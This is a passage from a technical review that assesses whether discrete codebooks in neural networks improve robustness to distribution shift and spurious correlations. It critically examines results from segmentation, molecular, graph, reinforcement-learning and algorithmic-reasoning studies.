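The method helps all three networks, but it helps the already strong ones least. Choosing a better network matters more, since nnU-Net without the shape dictionary beats a U-Net with it on both organs. Heavy augmentation works about as well as the dictionary. With another version of the U-Net, an augmentation method called BigAug scored 0.73 on the heart and 0.64 on the prostate, compared with 0.74 and 0.62 for the shape dictionary. However, the dictionary's segmentations contain fewer stray pieces and holes.

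Santhirasekaram and colleagues had warned that codebooks might not suit tumours, which vary much more in shape than organs do. *A Sheaf Theoretic Perspective for Robust Prostate Segmentation* (Santhirasekaram, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a later model from the group that assembles its output from learned shape components and uses several types of MRI scan at once. The model improved segmentation of both the prostate and prostate tumours on unfamiliar data. Because it adds topological constraints and extra scan types, this improvement does not show that a codebook alone would work for tumours.

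### Recent variations on the design

Saito and Hotta (2026), in *Multiple Domain Generalization Using Category Information Independent of Domain Differences*, use the codebook as the classifier. Half of its 512 codewords stand for background and half for the target, such as blood vessels. The model gives each pixel the class of the codeword nearest to its feature, so a segmentation error occurs when that codeword belongs to the wrong class. Vuong's theory predicts that these wrong assignments will dominate the error on a new domain.

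Saito and Hotta test the method on retinal photographs from three cameras, training on two and testing on the third. They measure intersection over union, the overlap between the prediction and the correct answer divided by the total area they cover, averaged over the classes. Across two base networks and three cameras, it rises by 0.3 to 2.4 points, with standard deviations mostly between 1 and 4 points. The evidence is stronger for cell nuclei in tissue samples from several hospitals, including organs absent from training. There the score rises from 74.5% to 77.0% with one network and from 74.4% to 77.4% with the other, with standard deviations of at most about 1.2 points. The method also trains half of each feature vector to hold information about the class and the other half about the source. They do not test the codebook without this separation, so either the codebook or the separation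 could be responsible for the gains.

Object detection has received less attention. *MonoWAD* (2024) describes a system that locates objects in three dimensions from a single camera, including in fog. Its codebook stores information about how features look in clear weather, and the system uses this as a reference to enhance foggy features. The system is trained on clear and foggy versions of the same scene, with a loss that pushes both to retrieve the same reference. Yang and colleagues' training has no such term, so nothing in it directly requires a clean image and its damaged version to share a codeword. The extra supervision requires matched pairs for each kind of weather, and a model trained this way on fog may not work well in snow.

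## Does a codebook remove spurious correlations?

A spurious correlation can break without the changes in appearance that fog, noise or a new style cause. In a photo of a cow on a beach, for example, the cow and the beach both look ordinary, and only the pairing is rare. A codebook would help here if it dropped the background and kept the animal, but it can just as easily do the opposite.

### A case with one shape and one background

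Let s be the shape in a picture and b its background, each either +1 or −1. The two agree in 95% of the training pictures, and the label is s. Suppose the encoder maps each picture to the feature (3b, s), so changing the background moves the feature three times as far as changing the shape.

With two codewords, splitting the pictures by background gives the smallest average squared error, 0.19, with codewords at (3, 0.9) and (−3, −0.9). Splitting by shape would put the codewords at (2.7, 1) and (−2.7, −1), with an error of 1.71. The lookup would not preserve the split by shape, because the feature (−3, 1) is closer to (−2.7, −1) than to the codeword for its own shape, (2.7, 1).

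The classifier now receives only the background. It does best by giving each codeword its most common label, which is right for 95% of the training pictures. If shape and background match in only 5% of the test pictures, its accuracy falls to 5%. Measuring worst-group accuracy would have revealed the problem before the shift, because the model mislabels every training picture in which shape and background don't match.

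If the encoder produces (3s, b) instead, the same calculation splits the pictures by shape, and the model is always right. Four codewords, one for each combination, also solve the problem.

| Feature | Codewords | Codewords record | Accuracy, 95% agreement | Accuracy, 5% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3b, s) | 2 | Background | 95% | 5% |
| (3s, b) | 2 | Shape | 100% | 100% |
| Either | 4 | Both | 100% | 100% |
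| Either | No codebook | n/a | 100% | 100% |

Whether a codebook removes spurious correlations depends on its size and on what its distance measures, not on discreteness alone. With two codewords and the feature (3b, s), the codebook causes the failure, because a classifier without one could read s from the second coordinate.

The four codewords also depend on the 5% of training pictures in which shape and background disagree. If the two always agreed, the encoder would produce only (3, 1) and (−3, −1) in training, so training would not move any codeword towards the other two combinations. A new picture with the feature (3, −1) would then probably map to (3, 1) and get the wrong label.

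### Which features does training keep?

The encoder in the example is fixed in advance. In a real model, the training loss determines how strongly each property of the input affects the feature.

An encoder that learns by reconstruction keeps whatever accounts for most of the variation in the input. In photographs, that often includes the background, which may fill more of the picture than the object does. Colour survives for the same reason. *Chroma-VAE* (2022) describes an autoencoder with continuous features, trained on digits whose colour predicts the label in the training set. The method confines the colour to a small part of the feature vector and trains a second classifier on the rest.

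A loss on the labels favours properties that predict them. This would help in the example, because shape predicts the label perfectly and background does so only 95% of the time. But the spurious property can also be the better predictor. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) analyses such a case using Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. The digit's shape matches the label 75% of the time, while its colour matches 85% of the time overall. The data come from two environments, or sources with different statistics, and colour matches the label 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other.

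A codebook with two codewords would do best in training by recording the colour. Four codewords could record both shape and colour, but that would not help here. When shape and colour point to different labels, colour is right more often (in 21.25% of all cases, against 11.25% for shape), so the best classifier for the training data would still predict the label from colour. Its accuracy is 85% in training and 10% in a test where colour matches the label 10% of the time.

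Lin and colleagues then construct a second dataset, MCOLOR, in which the roles are reversed. Colour matches the label 85% of the time in both environments, while shape matches it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Once the environments are mixed, the two datasets have exactly the same joint distribution of shape, colour and label. A method that learns only from inputs and labels cannot tell them apart, so whatever preference it has will be wrong for one of them. The test results show this (accuracy in per cent):

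| Method | Uses environment labels | Shape is stable (Colored MNIST) | Colour is stable (MCOLOR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| LfF | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

LfF gives more weight to examples that a first, biased model gets wrong, and EIIL uses such a model to guess the environments. IRM, or invariant risk minimisation, searches for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. It is the only method of the four that does well on both datasets, and the only one that is given each example's environment. Lin and colleagues prove that the difficulty is general. For any such mixed dataset, another process with different stable features could have produced the same data.

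The same result applies to a codebook trained on inputs and labels. Such a codebook can still introduce a preference, but this helps only if it happens to suit the shift. For example, the codewords of Mao and colleagues discard texture, which is useful when the test images are drawings.

Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) show in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* why strong compression need not remove spurious correlations. They study the minimal sufficient statistic, the most compressed representation that keeps everything in the input that helps predict the label. Their reference is ideal data that contain every combination of label and circumstance, such as cows in deserts and camels on pasture. They say a representation has spurious features if, on the ideal data, it contains information that the minimal sufficient statistic for those data does not determine.

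The minimal representation has no spurious features if the training data cover every possible input and only their frequencies are wrong, but it may have them if some inputs are missing. For example, if every cow in training stands on grass and every camel on sand, "grass or sand" is as compressed as "cow or camel" and predicts the label equally well, so a smaller codebook does not favor the animal over the background.

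Something other than the codebook has to indicate which features are stable. Environment labels can do this, and so can matched pairs, such as the same scene in clear weather and fog. Lin and colleagues show that information that is easier to collect, such as the time or place of a recording, can be enough under certain conditions. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) similarly sets out minimal assumptions for learning stable features on graphs without environment labels.

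### Molecules: a codebook with a separate filter

*Learning Invariant Molecular Representation in Latent Discrete Space* introduces iMoLD, the best-known attempt to combine a codebook with such a signal. iMoLD predicts properties of molecules, such as whether a compound inhibits HIV. It represents each molecule as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and uses a graph neural network to compute a feature vector for each atom from the atom and its neighbours.

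The model then takes these steps:

1. The codebook, with its residual connection, turns each atom's vector h into q(h) + h.
2. A second graph network, the scoring network, assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every coordinate of every atom's vector.
3. Multiplying the vectors by these scores gives the "invariant" part, and multiplying them by one minus the scores gives the "spurious" part.
4. The model pools each part over the atoms and predicts the label from the invariant part alone.

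Training adds three terms to the prediction loss. One is the usual commitment loss, and another keeps the average score near a chosen value. The third is meant to keep the invariant part the same when the spurious part changes. It attaches the spurious part of a randomly chosen molecule in the batch to the invariant part of the current one, and a small network has to recover the invariant part from the combination.

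This third term is a weak signal because the small network can satisfy it fully by copying the invariant part and ignoring the other, whatever information the two parts contain. The term therefore doesn't penalize a scoring network that puts spurious features in the invariant part. It still helps in practice, since removing it lowers the results in all four settings tested in the paper. But iMoLD uses no environment labels either, so the impossibility result applies to it, and any success depends on its inductive biases suiting molecules.

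The tests cover 18 datasets. Twelve come from the GOOD benchmark, whose three tasks are predicting activity against HIV, solubility (ZINC) and the results of 128 laboratory tests (PCBA). GOOD splits the data for each task by molecule size and by scaffold, the core structure of a molecule, and each split has a covariate-shift and a concept-shift version. *A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression* (2025) explains that in the concept-shift version, spurious correlations from training no longer hold in testing. The other six datasets come from DrugOOD, which contains only covariate shifts and splits the data by size, scaffold and assay, the experiment that produced the measurement.

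iMoLD has the best score on 16 of the 18 and the second best on the other two. The size of the lead varies. On one DrugOOD dataset split by assay, it scores 77.48, compared with 67.39 for ERM and 74.54 for the best rival. On PCBA with a covariate shift by scaffold, it scores 17.32 and a rival scores 17.20, with standard deviations of 0.31 and 0.46.

### How much of this comes from the codebook?

The iMoLD paper adds the codebook, with its residual connection, to plain ERM, and also removes it from the full model. The table gives means over ten runs, with standard deviations in brackets. The HIV scores are ROC-AUC, the percentage chance that the model ranks an active molecule above an inactive one. The PCBA scores are average precision, which suits tests where few molecules are active. Higher is better for both.

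| Setting | ERM | ERM with codebook | iMoLD without codebook | iMoLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV, scaffold, covariate shift | 69.55 (2.39) | 70.18 (1.07) | 70.18 (1.60) | 72.93 (2.29) |
| HIV, scaffold, concept shift | 72.48 (1.26) | 73.14 (1.99) | 72.88 (0.66) | 74.32 (1.63) |
| PCBA, size, covariate shift | 17.75 (0.46) | 17.84 (0.47) | 17.88 (1.57) | 18.02 (0.73) |
| PCBA, size, concept shift | 15.60 (0.55) | 16.59 (0.40) | 17.37 (0.82) | 18.21 (1.10) |

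Adding the codebook to ERM improves performance by 0.63, 0.66, 0.09 and 0.99 points. All but the last of these gains are smaller than one standard deviation and could easily be chance. The 0.99-point gain, on PCBA, is probably real, because with ten runs on each side the standard error of the difference is only about 0.2. It also occurs under a concept shift, where one would hope to see it, but there is no comparable gain under the HIV concept shift.

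The codebook looks more useful inside the full model, where removing it lowers the score by 2.75 and 1.44 points on HIV, 0.14 on the PCBA covariate shift and 0.84 on the PCBA concept shift. On the HIV covariate shift, the codebook alone and the rest of iMoLD alone each improve on ERM by 0.63 points, and together they improve on it by 3.38. Features may be easier for the scoring network to sort once the codebook has organised them. The other settings, such as the loss weights, may also have suited only the complete model, which would make the reduced versions look worse than they should.

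In any case, the codebook itself cannot be what erases spurious features in iMoLD, because its residual connection lets everything through. Take two features a and b. The codeword q(a) is at least as close to a as q(b) is, and q(b) is at least as close to b as q(a) is. Writing these as inequalities between squared distances and adding them gives

(a − b) · (q(a) − q(b)) ≥ 0

The outputs a + q(a) and b + q(b) are therefore at least as far apart as a and b were. No two atoms' features ever merge or even move closer together. The paper reports that the features of training and validation molecules are closer, in Wasserstein distance, after the codebook is added to ERM. If so, the reason must lie in how the encoder trains alongside a codebook, or in the pooling over atoms. (A version of iMoLD without the residual connection did worse in all four settings.)

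### Birds, faces and swapped backgrounds

Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA are standard image tests of spurious correlations and have been in use for years. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) still evaluates on all three and on a text dataset. Its method reweights the training examples instead of using a codebook.

Waterbirds consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto scenes of land or water. According to *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024), 73% of the training images show land birds on land, 22% show water birds on water, 4% show land birds on water, and 1% show water birds on land. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity has blond hair, and 1% of the training images show blond men.

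In ordinary training (ERM), a few counterexamples raise worst-group accuracy substantially. *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (2023) varies the share of Waterbirds images in which bird and background match. ERM's worst-group accuracy is 84.4% when 70% of them match, 71.3% at 95%, 48.7% at 99% and 30.3% at 100%.

No published study appears to compare a classifier that takes only codewords as input with one that takes continuous features on the worst groups of these datasets. The closest work is *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (Arefin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), whose method, CoBalT, uses a codebook for a different purpose.

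CoBalT has two stages. In the first, a network divides each image into up to four regions, such as a bird's body and the trees behind it, and assigns each region to a codeword. It learns this without class labels or group labels. The second stage trains a separate, ordinary classifier on the original images and uses the codewords only to decide which images it sees. For each place in a training batch, the method picks a codeword at random, then a class, then an image of that class containing that codeword. The probability of a class is proportional to

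(1 / number of images of that class with that codeword)^λ

where λ is 1 or 2. Suppose a codeword for water occurs in 950 images of water birds and 50 of land birds. With λ = 1, the method picks land birds 95% of the time. This goes well beyond equal shares. Images with several codewords soften the effect, because the method can also reach them through their other regions.

The table compares worst-group accuracy in per cent. Group DRO minimises the loss on the group where the model does worst, so it needs a group label for each training image. XRM infers groups from a model's mistakes, and SPARE finds them by k-means clustering early in training. "Validation" means a method uses group labels only to decide when to stop training or to tune its settings.

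| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 62.6 | 47.7 | 0.0 |
| XRM | None | 86.1 | 89.8 | 70.5 |
| CoBalT | None | 89.0 | 89.2 | 73.5 |
| SPARE | Validation | 89.8 | 90.3 | 83.0 |
| CoBalT | Validation | 90.6 | 88.0 | 79.0 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 89.9 | 88.9 | 78.5 |

(This version of Colored MNIST has five classes, and colour matches the class in 99.5% of the training images.)

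CoBalT raises worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 26 points over ERM and lowers average accuracy from 97.3% to 92.5%. That is a strong result for a method without group labels, but it does not show that codewords remove the background. CoBalT depends on some codewords recording the background, because it uses them to find the rare images in which a bird appears against an unusual background.

A codebook may not be essential even for this purpose. SPARE uses k-means clusters instead and does about as well as CoBalT on Waterbirds and better on the other two datasets. The two methods also differ in other ways, so a cleaner test would run k-means on CoBalT's region features.

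Codebook size affects robustness, as it did in the example with shapes and backgrounds. On CelebA, CoBalT's worst-group accuracy is 74.4% with 4 codewords, 88.3% with 8, 86.7% with 12 and 88.3% with 16. Four codewords are apparently too few to distinguish the groups that matter. The stopping point also affects robustness. When Arefin and colleagues stop training at the best average accuracy instead of the best accuracy on the inferred worst group, worst-group accuracy on CelebA drops from 89.2% to 81.1%.

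The method also assumes that the spurious property occupies its own part of the image, as water behind a bird does. Arefin and colleagues suggest that CoBalT has less of an advantage on Colored MNIST and CelebA because a digit's colour and a person's gender don't occupy separate regions. It does better where the regions are distinct, as in UrbanCars. That dataset has two misleading clues, since city cars usually appear on city streets beside objects such as fire hydrants, and country cars in the countryside beside animals. CoBalT reaches 80.0% accuracy on the worst group there, compared with 76.9% for SPARE.

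Replacing the background altogether is a harder test, because the new combinations may never have occurred in training. ImageNet-9 has nine broad classes of ImageNet photographs, with versions that swap or remove the background (accuracy in per cent):

| Method | Original | Background from same class | Background from random image | No background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.9 | 90.5 | 79.2 | 88.5 |
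| CIM | 97.7 | 89.8 | 81.1 | n/a |
| CoBalT | 97.9 | 91.2 | 80.1 | 90.0 |

CoBalT's gains over ERM are between 0.7 and 1.5 points. CIM, an earlier method, scores higher than CoBalT with random backgrounds, the version that most directly breaks the correlation, although Arefin and colleagues describe CoBalT as better than other methods on all the test sets. Resampling can only use counterexamples in the training set, and ImageNet-9's training images may have few.

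Two other experiments come close to testing this directly. *Discrete Factorial Representations as an Abstraction for Goal Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) represents coloured digits with two discretisation heads, then blanks out one head and decodes the other to see what each encodes. This examines whether the heads separate colour from shape, but does not test accuracy after the colours change. The TerraIncognita experiment of Long and colleagues involves new backgrounds, because each camera is in a different place, but average accuracy per location does not show whether the model still relied on the background.

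A direct test would take little compute. One could put codebooks of several sizes into the same network, train each version on Waterbirds, and compare their worst-group accuracy with that of a continuous version. Training a small classifier to predict the background from the codewords would then show whether the codebook had removed information about the background.

### Irrelevant pictures in the background

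Codebooks have worked better with backgrounds that are irrelevant but not misleading. *Representation Learning in Deep RL via Discrete Information Bottleneck* (Islam, Zang and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that learn to act from images. In one experiment, a random photograph is attached to every frame of an Atari game and changes only when a new game begins. The encoder learns by predicting which action led from one frame to a later one, and in one version a codebook with 32 heads quantises its output. A second network then learns to play from recorded games.

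| Game | Score without codebook | Score with codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 11.4 (2.7) | 12.8 (2.6) |
| Qbert | 878.6 (745.1) | 1100.0 (898.5) |
| Breakout | 19.8 (3.1) | 41.8 (7.3) |
| Seaquest | 915.2 (126.4) | 1058.4 (116.6) |

The numbers in brackets are the variation over five runs. The codebook more than doubles the score in Breakout. The other differences are uncertain, especially in Qbert, where the variation is several times the gain. In separate control tasks, Islam and colleagues found that a codebook combined with a second, noise-based bottleneck helped when the background contained distracting images and made little difference otherwise.

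This supports the idea that a bottleneck can filter out clutter, but the result depends largely on the training task. The photograph does not help to predict the action, so encoding it brings no benefit in training, and limited capacity favours discarding it. In Waterbirds the background does help to predict the label, so the same capacity limit would favour keeping it.

A bottleneck can also discard information the task needs. Islam and colleagues trained models to recognise human activities from video and wearable sensors, then tested them on people absent from the training data. Adding a codebook to the combined features lowered one model's F1 score from 71.83% to 63.22% and another's from 69.35% to 57.47%. Quantising each sensor's features as well raised the second model's score to 69.39%, about the same as without a codebook.

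### Recent work on graphs

Most recent methods for handling spurious correlations in graphs do not use a codebook. *Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information* (2025) splits each graph into a stable and a spurious part, and its training objective includes the information about the label that the two parts share. *SCL-GNN* (2026) trains a separate module to detect spurious links between node features and labels, then uses it to adjust the weights of a trained network.

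Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) report an exception in *VecFormer*, their paper on a graph transformer of the same name. They test the model on Cora and Citeseer, two citation networks of scientific papers, where the task is to predict each paper's topic. To create a shift, they add artificial features that correlate spuriously with the topic. The strongest rival, CaNet, is designed for shifts on graphs and has no codebook. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

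| Method | Cora, shifted | Cora, unshifted | Citeseer, shifted | Citeseer, unshifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 91.10 | 95.57 | 82.60 | 89.02 |
| CaNet | 97.30 | 95.94 | 95.33 | 89.57 |
| VecFormer | 98.85 | 97.91 | 97.45 | 94.94 |

VecFormer beats ERM by nearly 8 points on shifted Cora and nearly 15 on shifted Citeseer, but it beats CaNet by only about 2 points on each. Both VecFormer and CaNet do better on shifted data than on unshifted data. A model that ignored the artificial features should do about equally well on both if the papers in the two sets are equally hard to classify, so something besides removing spurious features may be involved.

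The codebook's role is hard to judge for two further reasons. First, VecFormer takes a weighted average of all the codewords, with larger weights for those most similar to the feature, instead of picking the nearest one, so its output can vary continuously. Second, the results on shifted data don't include a version of VecFormer without the codebooks. Zhou, Xia and colleagues compare it with an ordinary transformer, which does worse, but that transformer also uses a different attention mechanism.

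They chose the weighted average to avoid codebook collapse, which may be a wider problem in this field. *Graph is a Natural Regularization* (2025) points out that the usual remedies come from work on images and speech and have hardly been tested on graphs. Collapse may also affect iMoLD. Its codebooks have between 500 and 10,000 entries, but the paper does not report how many the model uses.

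## Do discrete messages between parts of a model help with new combinations?

The codebooks described so far mostly quantise a model's description of its input. Liu and colleagues instead quantise the messages that parts of a model send one another, and leave each part's state continuous. Their method, discrete-valued neural communication, is the main test of the idea that shared symbols help a model handle new combinations of familiar things. It improved most of the results they report, but in no test did they withhold a particular combination, such as a blue circle, from training. Later models that carry out algorithms step by step give stronger evidence for discrete states, though people chose what those states represent.

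### Where the codebook sits

Liu and colleagues add the same quantiser, with heads that share one codebook, to three kinds of network.

- A graph network has a node for each object and computes a vector for each pair of nodes. The quantiser acts on the sum of the vectors that arrive at a node. The node then uses the result, along with its own state, to work out how it will change.
- In a transformer, the quantiser acts on what attention gathers for each position in the last two layers, and the model adds the output to the position's existing vector.
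- Recurrent independent mechanisms (RIMs) are a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, split into modules. Here there are six modules, four of them active at each step. They exchange information by attention, and the quantiser acts on what each module receives before the module adds it to its own state.

The codebook therefore limits the information one part can receive from another at that point, but not the information a part stores. The limit is even looser in the transformer, because the earlier layers exchange continuous messages as usual.

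### Tasks that suit discrete messages

Liu and colleagues chose tasks that they expected to meet three conditions: communication between the parts matters, discrete symbols can express what the parts communicate, and the shift changes the messages as well as the inputs.

In their grid world, for example, coloured shapes occupy a 5 × 5 grid, and each receives a push in a random direction. A shape moves unless the edge of the grid or another shape blocks it, and the graph network has to predict the new positions. Nearly all the information a node needs from the others is whether the next cell is free, which takes one bit.

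Choosing tasks this way is reasonable for testing whether the method can work at all, but it means the results give little evidence of how often the method would help on tasks chosen for other reasons.

| Task | Network | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, 2D and 3D shapes | Graph | 5 objects | 3 or 2 objects |
| Three balls moving under physical laws | Graph | Radius 3 | Radius 2 |
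| Eight Atari games | Graph | From frame 50 | From frame 150, other version of the game |
| Sort-of-CLEVR, questions about pictures | Transformer | Random scenes | Random scenes |
| Adding numbers, then waiting | RIMs | 500 gap tokens | 1,000 gap tokens |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), pixel by pixel | RIMs | 14 × 14 pixels | Other resolutions |

All of these except Sort-of-CLEVR are out of distribution. In Sort-of-CLEVR, the training and test pictures both contain randomly placed shapes, and the description mentions no difference between them.

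For the shifted tasks, Liu and colleagues validated their models on a different version of the same shift, such as four objects or 200 gap tokens. This is better than tuning on the test setting, but in practice a developer may not know what kind of shift to expect. That concern is modest here because the gains held over a wide range of codebook sizes and numbers of heads.

### What the experiments found

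In the grid world, the codebook improved predictions for both three and two objects, a difference Liu and colleagues describe as statistically significant. It also helped when the balls changed size. On the adding task, the RIMs have to hold a sum in memory while they read meaningless gap tokens, and the codebook clearly improved their results when the gap doubled. On digits, the gain was moderate, and largest at the resolutions furthest from the training resolution.

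In the Atari experiments, the network predicts a representation of the next frame. On the main measure, a prediction is correct if it is the closest of all candidates to the representation of the true frame.

| Game | Continuous messages | Discrete messages | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 0.199 | 0.288 | 0.0002 |
| BankHeist | 0.822 | 0.846 | 0.00002 |
| Berzerk | 0.608 | 0.623 | 0.066 |
| Boxing | 0.923 | 0.950 | 0.69 |
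| DoubleDunk | 0.868 | 0.879 | 0.044 |
| MsPacman | 0.201 | 0.233 | 0.052 |
| Pong | 0.144 | 0.297 | 0.0004 |
| SpaceInvaders | 0.046 | 0.082 | 0.010 |

Discrete messages score higher in all eight games, and the score for Pong doubles, though it is still low. The paper reports six significant improvements and calls the others marginally significant, but only five have p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05. Berzerk and MsPacman are marginal, and Boxing, at 0.69, is far above the threshold. Dividing the threshold by eight, the simplest correction for testing eight games, leaves only Alien, BankHeist and Pong significant.

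The p-values are also hard to reconcile with the spread of the scores. BankHeist has the smallest p-value, but its gain is only about half a standard deviation, while Alien's is more than one. An ordinary t-test with equal numbers of runs would give Alien a smaller p-value than BankHeist. A test that compares runs in pairs could explain the discrepancy.

It is unclear which shift these games test. Starting at frame 150 instead of frame 50 shows the network a later stage of play, but the test also uses a different version of each game, and versions can differ in how many frames an action lasts. A network that performs better might have learned more general rules about how objects move, or it might just be less sensitive to the timing.

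On Sort-of-CLEVR, the transformer answers questions about one object (unary), two objects (binary) or three (ternary). The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the spread in brackets.

| Messages | Unary | Binary | Ternary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 97.75 (0.83) | 76.00 (1.41) | 57.25 (1.30) |
| Discrete, 1 head | 98.50 (0.50) | 80.50 (7.53) | 58.50 (4.72) |
| Discrete, 8 heads | 98.75 (0.43) | 88.00 (0.82) | 62.67 (1.70) |
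| Discrete, 16 heads | 98.00 (0.89) | 84.00 (2.94) | 61.33 (2.62) |

With eight heads, the codebook adds 12 points on binary questions, 5.4 on ternary questions and only 1 on unary questions, where the baseline was already close to perfect. This fits the claim that discrete messages help when the parts need to communicate. With one head, the gains on binary and ternary questions are smaller than the variation between runs, so splitting the message seems to matter. But the test scenes resemble the training scenes, so the experiment tests ordinary generalisation. Limited capacity could also explain the gains without reusable symbols.

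### Are these new combinations?

*Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of novelty. In the first, the objects and their relations stay the same but their features combine in new ways, as with the blue circle. In the second, the set of objects changes, for example from two stacked blocks to three.

Liu and colleagues have no test of the first kind. The grid world is a test of the second kind, but in the easier direction. A network that has seen five objects at once has had plenty of practice with pairs and triples, and with fewer objects on the grid, blocked moves become rarer. (They did not go above five because a fuller grid leaves the shapes little room to move.)

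The codebook may help here by absorbing noise, which is a simpler explanation than reuse. The paper lists five object slots for the graph network. If all five remain in use when the scene contains two objects, the three empty slots may send messages unlike any in training. The lookup would replace each unfamiliar sum of messages with a familiar codeword. One could test this by blocking messages from the empty slots in the continuous network and checking whether it then performs as well as the discrete one.

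The remaining tests change size, timing, length or resolution, so the gains on them are evidence that the model is robust, but not that it has symbols it can recombine. None of the experiments swaps one part of a model for another.

### Adapting the bottleneck to the input

A fixed codebook gives a crowded scene the same number of bits as an empty one. A follow-up by Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2022), *Adaptive Discrete Communication Bottlenecks with Dynamic Vector Quantization*, lets the model vary the number of bits with the input. The model has a pool of N quantisers, each with its own codebook, number of heads G and codebook size L. A small network compares the message with a learned key for each quantiser and selects one. A penalty proportional to G ln L, the logarithm of the number of possible outputs, discourages the selection of a larger quantiser than necessary.

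In the hierarchical version, the quantisers form a chain from most heads to fewest. Each one quantises the output of the one before, and the model picks which point in the chain to take its message from.

The paper extends the earlier capacity bound to this design. The term for capacity becomes an average over the quantisers, weighted by how often the model uses each, and a new term covers the cost of having a choice:

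√((2N ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n)

where n is the number of training examples and δ the accepted probability of failure. This cost is large. The paper's multi-agent experiments use between 1 and 4 heads and codebooks of 16 to 256 entries. With δ = 0.05, even a model that always picked the smallest of these quantisers would have a worse bound than one that always used the largest, whatever the number of examples. The theorem therefore favours adaptive quantisation in that setting only if it lowers the training loss. Like the original bound, it also assumes that training and test data share a distribution.

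The published version, *Adaptive Discrete Communication Bottlenecks with Dynamic Vector Quantization for Heterogeneous Representational Coarseness* (2023), adds a test under distribution shift. The test images are new ones from the grid world and seven Atari games, each cropped in one of ten ways that never occur in training. The table shows the scores for four of the eight tasks, where higher is better.

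| Task | Test data | Continuous | Fixed codebook | Adaptive, hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | Unshifted | 0.674 | 0.672 | 0.692 |
| Grid world | Shifted | 0.410 | 0.559 | 0.601 |
| Berzerk | Unshifted | 0.436 | 0.584 | 0.580 |
| Berzerk | Shifted | 0.335 | 0.483 | 0.512 |
| Pong | Unshifted | 0.169 | 0.201 | 0.225 |
| Pong | Shifted | 0.109 | 0.120 | 0.145 |
| MsPacman | Unshifted | 0.152 | 0.135 | 0.057 |
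| MsPacman | Shifted | 0.099 | 0.110 | 0.051 |

The grid world gives the clearest sign that a codebook can help specifically with a shift. The fixed codebook makes no difference there without the shift but adds 0.149 with it. In Berzerk, it adds 0.148 with or without the shift, so the gain reflects a better model overall. These two tasks account for more than two thirds of the fixed codebook's total gain under shift. Pong, the first paper's most striking success, gains only 0.011 here.

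Adapting the bottleneck improves performance less than introducing the codebook did. On shifted data, the hierarchical version beats the fixed codebook in seven of the eight tasks, by 0.015 to 0.073, but most of these differences are within the reported variation between runs. In the eighth task, MsPacman, it scores roughly half as much as the fixed codebook. The model tends to use smaller quantisers for tasks on which it scores badly. Liu and colleagues suggest that hard tasks may need stronger regularisation, or that the model may fail to find the right setting and end up with too little capacity. The second explanation seems to fit MsPacman better.

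The follow-up also tests groups of agents that send each other messages about what they can see. In one game, three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding, and in the other, a team must avoid moving ghosts. The hierarchical version beats the fixed codebook in both games. But the fixed codebook has one head and 16 codewords, so its messages carry 4 bits, while the adaptive model can use up to 32. A fixed codebook with 32 bits would show whether the advantage comes from adapting or just from the larger messages. Another complication is that the pool can include an option to leave the message continuous, which improved results on some tasks.

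### Larger problems made of the same steps

Some problems can be solved at larger sizes by repeating the same small step more times. For example, finding the shortest routes through a network uses the same operations for 1,000 points as for 10. A neural network that has learned the step still tends to fail on larger cases, because each repetition adds a small error to its internal state and the errors accumulate.

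The three-codeword example shows why discrete states could prevent this. Suppose the correct state is (0, 0), but an error at each step moves the model's state 0.1 to the right. After 15 steps, a continuous model has reached (1.5, 0), which is closer to the codeword (2, 0) than to the correct one. If the model quantises after every step, it returns to (0, 0) each time, so the errors don't accumulate.

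Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, built a graph network that passes discrete messages. Every node and edge is in one of a finite number of states. Each node receives one message, from a single neighbour, and the message is discrete because it depends only on the states involved. Quantising values such as distances would lose information, so the network keeps them in a separate channel, where they only affect which neighbour a node attends to.

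The training graphs have at most 16 nodes. The table compares the model with Pointer Graph Network, an earlier continuous model, on graphs of 1,600 nodes (per cent correct):

| Task | Continuous, single nodes | Continuous, whole graphs | Discrete, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 98.5 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Depth-first search | 23.1 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Shortest paths | 84.5 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Minimum spanning tree (Prim) | 66.8 | 0.0 | 100 |
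| Maximum independent set | 98.9 | 5.2 | 100 |

Even with 98.5% of nodes correct, the continuous model makes about 24 mistakes per graph, so it never solves a whole one. When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova remove the discrete states and keep the rest of their design, their model does no better than the earlier ones, so discreteness is clearly necessary here. Because there are finitely many states, they could also check every possible transition and prove that the trained network is correct on graphs of any size, a guarantee that no benchmark score can provide.

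The network relies on detailed supervision in training, where it is given the correct state of every node after every step of the algorithm. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova tried training without this supervision only on breadth-first search, and no model reached a perfect validation score. The best models learned states that suited the training graphs but represented the wrong thing, each node's distance from the start, so they fail when a distance exceeds the number of states.

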